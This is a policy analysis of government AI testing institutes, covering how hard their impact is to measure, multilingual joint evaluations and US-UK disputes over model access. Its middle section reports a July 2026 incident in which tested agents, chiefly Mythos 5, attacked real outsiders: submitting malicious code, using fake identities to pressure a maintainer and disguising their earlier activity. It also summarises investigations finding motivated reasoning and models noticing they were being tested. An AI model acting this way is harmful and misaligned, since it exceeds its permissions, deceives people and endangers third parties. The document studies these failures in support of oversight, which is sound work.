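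Suppose testers find 100 such flaws and the risks are independent. Repairing them all would prevent an average of 0.25 attacks, which could be well worth the cost if an attack would have killed thousands of people. But without repairs, there would still be about a 78% chance of a year without any of these attacks. A year without an attack is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the repairs worked as if they did nothing. This likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that a year without an attack is only weak evidence that the repairs worked.

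A rise in attacks is also hard to interpret. Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The attackers may have used open-weight models, which the institutes' repairs do not affect, and there might have been even more attacks without the tests. There is no good comparison group, because institutes choose to test the most capable models, which differ from the rest in many other ways.

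Governments could measure some of the steps between testing and its effects. Developers could record whether their own staff had already found each flaw, how long the repair took and whether it survived a second round of testing. An institute could then publish totals without describing any attack. The British government's annual report includes no such figures. Its only indicator for trustworthy technology is the share of adults who say they have come across potentially harmful content online. That share was 66% in the middle of 2025, and it could stay the same however well or badly a testing institute did its work.

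Developers' own opinions provide a little evidence. Anthropic values governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. It says that combining this expertise with knowledge of machine learning lets governments evaluate particular attacks and defences. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that CAISI should become stronger, because no single US state can match its expertise, resources and access. OpenAI also wants one national set of rules for frontier safety, so its support for a federal tester is partly self-interested.

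Anthropic's reason is the more awkward one for an international body, which would depend on its members to share what they know about attackers.

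## Can a government test dangerous abilities safely?

To learn whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, testers have to let it try one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does this on its simulated networks, called cyber ranges, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. In July 2026 it also gave the AI agents it was testing access to the open internet, and some of them used that access against people who had nothing to do with the test.

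### The July 2026 incident

Most of what the public knows about the events comes from AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. The institute ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new range with an existing one. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside their task in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Agents also sent messages meant to get real people, or their AI coding tools,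 to run harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The most serious attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

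On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.

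The institute had let the agents use the internet to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The most damaging admission is that staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

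Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, which hosts the project. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties and said it would ask METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had by then searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour.

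### Repairs to the testing

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. Later that month, AISI (2026) set itself a stricter standard, which requires a test environment to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

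By December the institute was running its hardest cyber tests again. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult range the institute had built so far, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Testers will need harder ranges to measure the next models, and those models will be better at finding gaps in the containment.

### The October investigation

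During the incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If the model had good grounds for this, the fault lay mostly with the test; if not, the model had also failed to act reliably as its makers intended, which is a failure of alignment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which it was. All six researchers work at the institute.

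The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, giving it a summary of its work so far. Models often rely on such summaries during long tasks because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet. In separate trials, they stopped and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

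After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the task. But when left to continue, it carried on with the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that this would harm real people. For three of those five, the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so that part of the result depends on the wording of the question.

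Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often pointed to a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use them. Sometimes it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training that could confirm this.

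The researchers gave eight models 100 invented cyber challenges, again in simulation, to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
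| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Six of the eight models tried to attack at least once, so the problem extended beyond Mythos 5 and beyond Anthropic. The low scores are harder to interpret because when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, which suggests that they might attack more often where it was easier.

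Simulation makes this kind of test safe, since no real person can be at the other end, but it also weakens the evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes using the method on Astra before the model's release. In 89% of the runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it may behave differently on a real network. AISI will therefore sometimes have to choose between a safe test and a realistic one, and that choice becomes harder the more easily models recognise a simulation.

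### Anthropic's own analysis

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day, 23 October. The paper reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which is consistent with the institute's figures. The two groups had exchanged findings as they worked, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

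According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both Anthropic and Järviniemi and colleagues found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because the models had noticed they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to training. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Anthropic knows far more about how it trained these models, but it has a commercial interest in the training having worked.

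Anthropic's earlier tests found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute's figures were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for Mythos 5. The tests used different scenarios and counted different things, but both showed a clear improvement. Because the results for Mythos 5.1 are so far apart, neither can be taken as the rate at which it would misbehave in ordinary use.

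The two organisations also differ in emphasis when discussing the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the incident with three in the company's own testing. In those three, a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment had connected Anthropic's models to the internet, whereas the UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The institute has studied the model's faults at length, but it also acknowledged its own in August. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), but nobody has established a link with the incident.

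### Would one international tester be safer than many national ones?

The programmer Willison (2026) wrote bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Testing itself creates this hazard, because a testing body runs highly capable models with their safeguards off and has them work on attacks. Members of the public usually can't run such models without safeguards, so an accident at a testing body could be worse than one elsewhere.

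An international body might concentrate that hazard. It could hold models from more developers and a larger store of successful attack methods, which would make it an attractive target for spies, though theft played no part in the July incident. A shared tester can also spread a mistake. The news outlet ITPro traced misconfigurations behind other 2026 incidents, at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, to a single outside testing firm. A pause in testing would also affect more governments. Other testers could continue when the UK institute stopped its riskiest tests for two months, but if the only body doing such work had stopped, every member would have gone without new results.

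The risk of an incident also grows when many institutes run the same dangerous test separately. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. If ten national institutes had each run the same test once, independently and with the same settings, the chance of at least one such incident would have been about 90%. An international body could reduce the total number of dangerous runs by testing in one well-protected place and sharing the results. This would work only if its members gave up their own versions of the test, and governments that want to keep national security work secret may refuse.

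A joint body would also need help with its cyber defences. The UK institute could turn to its own country's cyber agency, but a joint body would probably have to borrow that expertise from a member state, and the other members might worry about what that state's agency could see while helping.

### Would it have been as open?

In the institute's favour, it discovered its own failure, published it within a week and then studied it in detail. The Harvard security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a good group" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institute also compares well with the companies. In July, OpenAI took a week to notice that its agent had spent days hacking a company, according to iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes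 a January incident that the company did not identify until August, after its first search of old transcripts had missed it.

Some of this openness was hard to avoid. The malicious code was on a public website, somebody had already challenged it, and GitHub had to be told. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in the previous two weeks, which made another admission less embarrassing. The institute also presented the episode partly as a success, a case of finding dangerous behaviour in "a controlled evaluation", although its controls had failed.

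But outsiders could hardly have discovered the faulty instructions, the lack of live monitoring or the outdated judgement about internet access. The institute volunteered all three, which is better evidence of its openness than the disclosure itself.

The institute is part of a British government department, so it needed only one government's agreement to publish. In an international body, the host country, the developer's home country and the country of the person targeted might all ask to see the report first, and any of them could have a reason to delay it or remove details. But a body with many members would find it harder to hide a failure than a single government, which has fewer people to persuade. A state whose citizen had been a target could demand an account and publish its own. An international body would probably have reported the incident more slowly and in less detail, but would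 have been less likely to cover it up completely.

Someone harmed by an international body's agent might also find it harder to get compensation. The Record reports that the recent incidents have raised questions about liability. International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in national courts, so if the agent damaged somebody's software, the owner might have nowhere to sue unless the founding treaty provided for claims.

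The treaty could also require the body's director to publish reports of serious incidents by a fixed deadline, without asking the members, and to give an outside investigator the full transcripts. The UK institute published quickly by choice, and in October it was sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review, but a future director or minister could choose differently.

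## What came of the joint testing exercises?

The institutes in the Network have tested AI models together three times since November 2024, mostly using models that anyone could download. They wanted to know whether institutes in different countries could measure the same model in the same way. They could do so on a simple maths test, once they had worked out why their first scores differed. They found it harder to agree when a grader had to judge whether an answer was harmful.

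| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, before the San Francisco meeting | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension and ability in 14 languages |
| February 2025, Paris | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks |
| July 2025, Vancouver | Singapore and UK | Unnamed models, one closed and the rest open | AI agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking tasks |

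### How three institutes got three scores

For the first exercise, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that each team showed the model eight solved examples and had it write out its reasoning. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet the model got 96.4% of the answers right in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. It got 94.8% right in the British test.

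For example, suppose a test asks how many pencils a shop can sell if it has six boxes of 12 and five pencils are broken. The model multiplies, subtracts and ends with "so the shop can sell 67 pencils". One institute's scoring program might take the last number in the text, 67, and mark the answer right. Another's might look for a number after the words "The answer is", find none, and mark the same answer wrong. Limits on length can also affect the score. Institutes cap the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) a model may write, and a model that reaches the cap while still multiplying is cut off before it gives an answer.

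The way the programs extracted answers and the token limits caused the real gap. The teams found these causes by sharing code and reading the model's answers together. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%, a correction of about one question in 16. The experts had met every week during the exercise, which suggests that agreeing even on school maths results takes a lot of work.

The institutes' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, though none of them made a mistake. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the text, so it can show whether a model makes things up. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's answer that is correct and the share of the correct answer that the model gave. The UK institute used basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore gave it four examples and got 77.5. The US institute asked for step-by-step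 reasoning, spent longer improving its instructions and got 82.7.

All three scores are legitimate. The British one is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to the most the model can do. But if a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more, one institute's score would have triggered the rule and the other two would not have. States would therefore have to agree on how hard testers should try, as well as on the threshold.

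The Network, now called NAAIMES, has since written guidance on this problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to grade answers in the same way, but to let the instructions vary between models when the aim is to find out what each model can do. This is sensible advice for a laboratory, but under a treaty it would allow disputes, because a tester could still choose how much effort to put into each model.

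### Grading answers in ten languages

The exercise at the Paris summit tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes translated requests involving crime, privacy and copyright, along with attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. They produced about 6,000 new prompts in languages including French, Korean, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Another AI model graded the answers, and the participating institutes checked its grades by hand.

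*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where English did worse. Japan found a much larger gap in one category, where attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

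The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15.0%. The grader was worse at catching unacceptable answers than these averages suggest. In one set of 400 Japanese answers from each model, the human graders found 81 unacceptable answers from one model and 30 from the other. The automated grader caught 41 and 11 of these, respectively. It raised no false alarms in either set, so all its errors made the models look safer than they were. A common cause of these errors was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help.

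Human graders disagreed too. The French and English versions of one answer described ways to disable copyright protection in similar detail, but only the French grader thought it was enough to act on. National law also affected what counted as harm. One prompt asked for help with misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's institute pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright there since 2016. An international body could write a common grading guide, but its members would first have to agree on which country's laws and customs it should follow.

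These results are the strongest evidence for joint work from the exercises. Few national institutes could find expert speakers of ten languages on their own, and an English-only test would have missed the Japanese weakness. The numbers are rough because most languages had few graders and the results came from a single run. The Japanese team also noted that graders could see the automated verdicts while making their own, which may have made the two agree more often.

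The UK led separate hacking tests on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. The tests included 40 tasks from the public benchmark Cybench, run ten times each in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, run ten times each. This time the teams agreed on their instructions in advance and used the same British software, Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results, as they had in November.

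### Testing agents

The third exercise dealt with AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. Nine members took part and published the results in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this the largest test the Network's members had run.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that no mistake could affect a real person. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others looked innocent but hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller, open one in about 23%. Two other models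 graded the agents, and they disagreed with human graders more often than the automated grader had in Paris. Depending on the language, one differed from the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%.

Much of the disagreement was about what should count as safe. When an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask the user a question, the human graders failed it for starting, but some automated graders passed it because it hadn't finished. People could also reasonably disagree about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

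A low rate of harm could also be misleading. In Farsi, the agents often left harmful tasks half done that they would have finished in English. Canada's institute concluded that this was because the agents were worse at using the translated tools, not because they were more cautious. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

The UK institute led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia's institute and the EU AI Office on two open models. The testers changed one setting at a time to see how much each affected the score. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, but raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's score. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their statistical analysis but as Model F in their closing list of findings, and UK AISI also names Model F in its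 summary. The report contains this inconsistency even though contributors from nine members worked on it.

Some failures were the testers' fault. One task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and that error caused four of ten attempts to fail. On one of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of test-environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Skilled agents might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may still understate the models' abilities. Faulty instructions also contributed to the UK institute's July 2026 incident.

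Three members ran tests themselves in the first exercise, four in the second, and six in the third if France's and Korea's variations on the main test count. This is modest evidence that technical skill is spreading beyond Britain and the US. Singapore has done as much as anyone to spread it, since it helped lead all three exercises and wrote the grading guides for the second and third.

### Guidance in 2026

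The Network has produced guidance in 2026, with no sign of a fourth joint exercise. The closest thing to one was a test by two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how they checked whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, when nobody is trying to trick them.

In February the Network published a list of points its members agreed on, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members had not agreed on how much information testers should share or how flexible a standard report should be.

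The Network's first full guidance document followed in July, when the Network met in Seoul. It covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how a model tends to behave and human uplift studies, though the Network may cover them later. These include most of the work that a government can use to judge how dangerous a model is. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will turn to agents next.

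### Who belongs, and who leads

The Network still has the ten members it started with, nine countries and the EU. Germany and Italy were possible members when the US announced the plan in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but neither was listed as a member in July 2026.

The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator at the same time. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, confirmed the new name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the statement to 8 December. The new name suits the Network's work, since its exercises had always been more about measurement than about deciding whether a model was safe.

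The US has become less visible in the joint tests. It helped lead the first, contributed only comments and analysis to the second, and is not among the listed participants in the third. It is still involved, however. The US institute hosted the San Diego meeting, the hacking tests in the third exercise used its version of Cybench, and the July guidance builds on a draft NIST wrote for American use. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American reasons for taking part, which include promoting innovation and practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

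That aim would be hard to reconcile with Chinese membership. China signed the Bletchley statement and now has its own institute, but it has never belonged to the Network. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries are moving further apart on AI diplomacy. The exercises have included Mandarin and Cantonese, but Australia and Singapore ran Mandarin tests and Canada graded the Cantonese.

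None of the models the Network has named was Chinese either. Its members could test one without China's permission, since the exercises have mostly used open-weight models and many leading Chinese models are open-weight too.

### What the Network has not tried

The exercises show that friendly governments can agree on technical methods when little is at stake. They provide almost no evidence about whether companies would give an international body their unreleased models. The models in the first two exercises were already public. The third included a closed model that the participants did not name. Singapore and Korea both ran it, which is consistent with ordinary paid access. The US and UK have tested unreleased models together, but outside the Network.

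The Network has also not jointly tested the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. In 2024, the institutes resolved differences in their results by showing each other their code and the model's full answers. In a serious test of hacking or biology, those answers might contain a working cyberattack or instructions for making a biological weapon. Canada's institute argues for openness in general but would withhold this kind of detail, according to UK AISI. If members kept such answers to themselves, they could get different scores for a dangerous model and have no way to find out which was right.

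The Network has not given a joint verdict on a model. It warned against treating its Paris results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but do not reveal which did better. One came from Google and the other from a company based in France, whose institute took part. Withholding the scores is reasonable in a study of methods, and there is no evidence that France or anyone else asked for it. Still, it means no member has yet had to publicly endorse an embarrassing result about a company from its own country. The UK institute did publish a bad result for a named OpenAI model, but it was acting alone and the company was American.

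Several institutes could run a harder exercise without needing secret models. They could agree on a method in advance, test a well-known commercial model without seeing each other's scores, and publish all the results, naming the developer. The three teams in the first exercise had already discussed registering their plans before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

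## Do the US and UK share models and sensitive findings?

American companies have repeatedly let the UK institute test their models before release. But in September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British until US agencies had tested them. The White House reportedly dropped the request within three weeks. It is much harder to establish whether the two governments also share sensitive findings with each other.

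Sharing should be at least as easy for the US and UK as for any other pair of states. They have exchanged intelligence since the Second World War, and their AI safety institutes have worked together almost from the start. If they share well, that is only weak evidence that less friendly states would too. But an obstacle that stops them would probably stop most other pairs.

### Cooperation up to the summer of 2026

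The US and UK governments signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI safety in April 2024. Their AI safety institutes planned to align their methods, share information about models' abilities and risks, consider exchanging staff, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

Unreleased models belong to the companies, so neither government could promise one to the other. A developer usually keeps a model on its own servers and lets each institute use it remotely, so two institutes can test the same model without either handing it to the other. After the US institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, the US and UK institutes tested unreleased models together, and in 2025 both looked for flaws in the companies' safeguards.

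In September 2025, the US and UK signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, another non-binding memorandum, in which they promised a closer partnership between their two institutes. The US suspended work on the deal that December over trade disagreements, but British testers still had access to American models the following spring.

One of those models was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company considered too powerful for general release. Most American companies could not use it, but the UK institute tested it in April 2026 and a newer version in May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

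### Anthropic holds back Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

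British testers were not completely shut out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's own tests of the model, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which went on general release. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The institute could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any customer, but those safeguards would have blocked many of the tasks it most wanted to set.

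The independent evaluator METR did test the new model, and the system card cites its results on how much the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic was therefore still using outside testers, and the British government was in a worse position than a private organisation.

In the same week, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classes as having "critical" cybersecurity capability. So in early September, one American developer was sharing a highly sensitive model with the British while another was not.

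The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies to make models safer. But eWeek, again citing the Financial Times, reported private concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Kelly described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. That would make the companies the source of the problem, but later that month Politico reported that the US government was involved.

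### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, says Politico relied on a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The request is therefore one of the better-attested events in this episode, although the White House did not answer either outlet's questions on the record.

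The senior official gave Politico two reasons. One was that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them, but it can also help attackers exploit them. If American agencies get the model first, they can look for holes in their own networks before anyone else can.

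The official's other reason was that the US should go first "because they're American companies", which the official said had been the policy for every new frontier model. The two reasons would lead to different arrangements. The security concern should fade once the agencies have made their repairs, but the companies' nationality would remain a reason for the US to go first.

The security argument also has a weakness. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the UK institute's chief scientist, has said AI companies' own security could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, keeping a model from a few British testers removes only a small part of the danger. Doing so may still be worthwhile for a short time, since every group of users creates another way for a model or its most dangerous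 outputs to leak.

Anthropic appeared to comply with the request, and both companies declined to comment. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Burnham and Trump had met at the UN in New York on 22 September, two days before the story broke.

### Did the request cause the first refusal?

According to Butcher and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, the White House's intervention prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's story, so this explanation can be right only if the White House made its request well before the press learned of it.

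It may have done so. The official described an existing policy, and Anthropic's launch announcement had already mentioned coordinating with the US government over foreign access. But OpenAI's Astra reached the UK institute that same week. US agencies may have finished with Astra but not with Mythos 5.1, or officials may have applied the policy less evenly than the one who spoke to Politico suggested.

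Three more models complicate the count: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. But Politico's report concerned new models in general, and these three were already on sale when it appeared. At most, the British missed the chance to test them before release.

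| Model | Release in 2026 | What is known about the UK institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | None before release; the institute had tested it by 23 October |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Tested before release |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly none before release; the institute had tested it by 23 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly none before release |
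| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | Almost certainly tested before release |

### Access returns

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give the UK institute early access to their models without displeasing the White House. Butcher and Kommersant, both drawing on the Telegraph, attribute the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. They name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies whose unreleased models the institute would see.

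All of these accounts go back to one newspaper, the Telegraph. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about its report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But the UK institute's investigation of Mythos 5, published on 23 October, includes results for Mythos 5.1. Its researchers had therefore obtained the model by then, which is consistent with the Telegraph's account.

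Mythos 5.2 provides better evidence, because the dispute was about access before release. Anthropic launched it on 9 November. Two days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the model's system card and listed a section on testing by the UK institute among those on alignment. British testers almost certainly had the model before the launch, because their results appear in the card. Other organisations could now also apply for Mythos through programmes that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "recently expanded".

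None of this proves that Britain now gets models as early as the US does. A rule that US agencies go first would still allow British access before release, as long as those agencies finished early enough to leave the UK institute some time.

The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between two newspaper stories. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between the launch and the reported reversal, and Anthropic replaced the model after 69 days. An institute that got each new model 40 days after launch would have spent more than half of those 69 days waiting. By the time it finished a long test, developers and customers might already have been moving to the next version.

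### A veto, or a valuable partnership?

These events may show that the state with jurisdiction over the developers can veto everyone else's access, including its closest ally's. The US government interrupted access without a formal ban. According to Kommersant, which cites Politico, the companies did not object to the request.

The companies had reason to take the request seriously, because an order could follow. In June the US government had used export controls to stop Anthropic from supplying its newest models to foreigners. By July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the latest models, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve companies' releases,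 but Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, saw a shift of power from the companies to the state.

The other reading is that the partnership was valuable enough for Washington to restore it within weeks. Stan reports that Bloomberg calls the UK institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its staff had found flaws in American safeguards that the developers had missed. Trump's administration let the British back in even though he was hostile to outside oversight and had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. There is no clear sign that Britain gave up its plans to regulate in return. The day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

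Britain's usefulness may not fully explain the reversal. The Straits Times saw it as a sign of a softer American position on international AI safety efforts. Two days before the reversal, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the administration was changing its mind about safety in general, it might have restored access even without Narayan's lobbying. His part is hard to judge because what he offered or argued is not public.

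The evidence for a veto is stronger, and the later restoration of access does little to weaken it. A US government with a veto could easily decide to let a useful ally back in, so the restoration is about as likely whether or not Washington has one. The companies' compliance is better evidence. If the US had no real power over them, at least one would probably have kept giving the British new models while the request stood, and no report describes a company doing so. The partnership's value explains why Washington used its power only briefly, but Washington also decided when to stop using it.

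The US veto is political and has limits. The US can't easily keep a model from foreign testers once it is on sale worldwide, and it has no comparable power over Chinese developers. But British law could not remove the veto. If Parliament required access before release and Washington forbade it, an American company would be more likely to delay its British launch than to defy Washington, because its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its computing power are under American law.

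### What the veto would mean for a joint body

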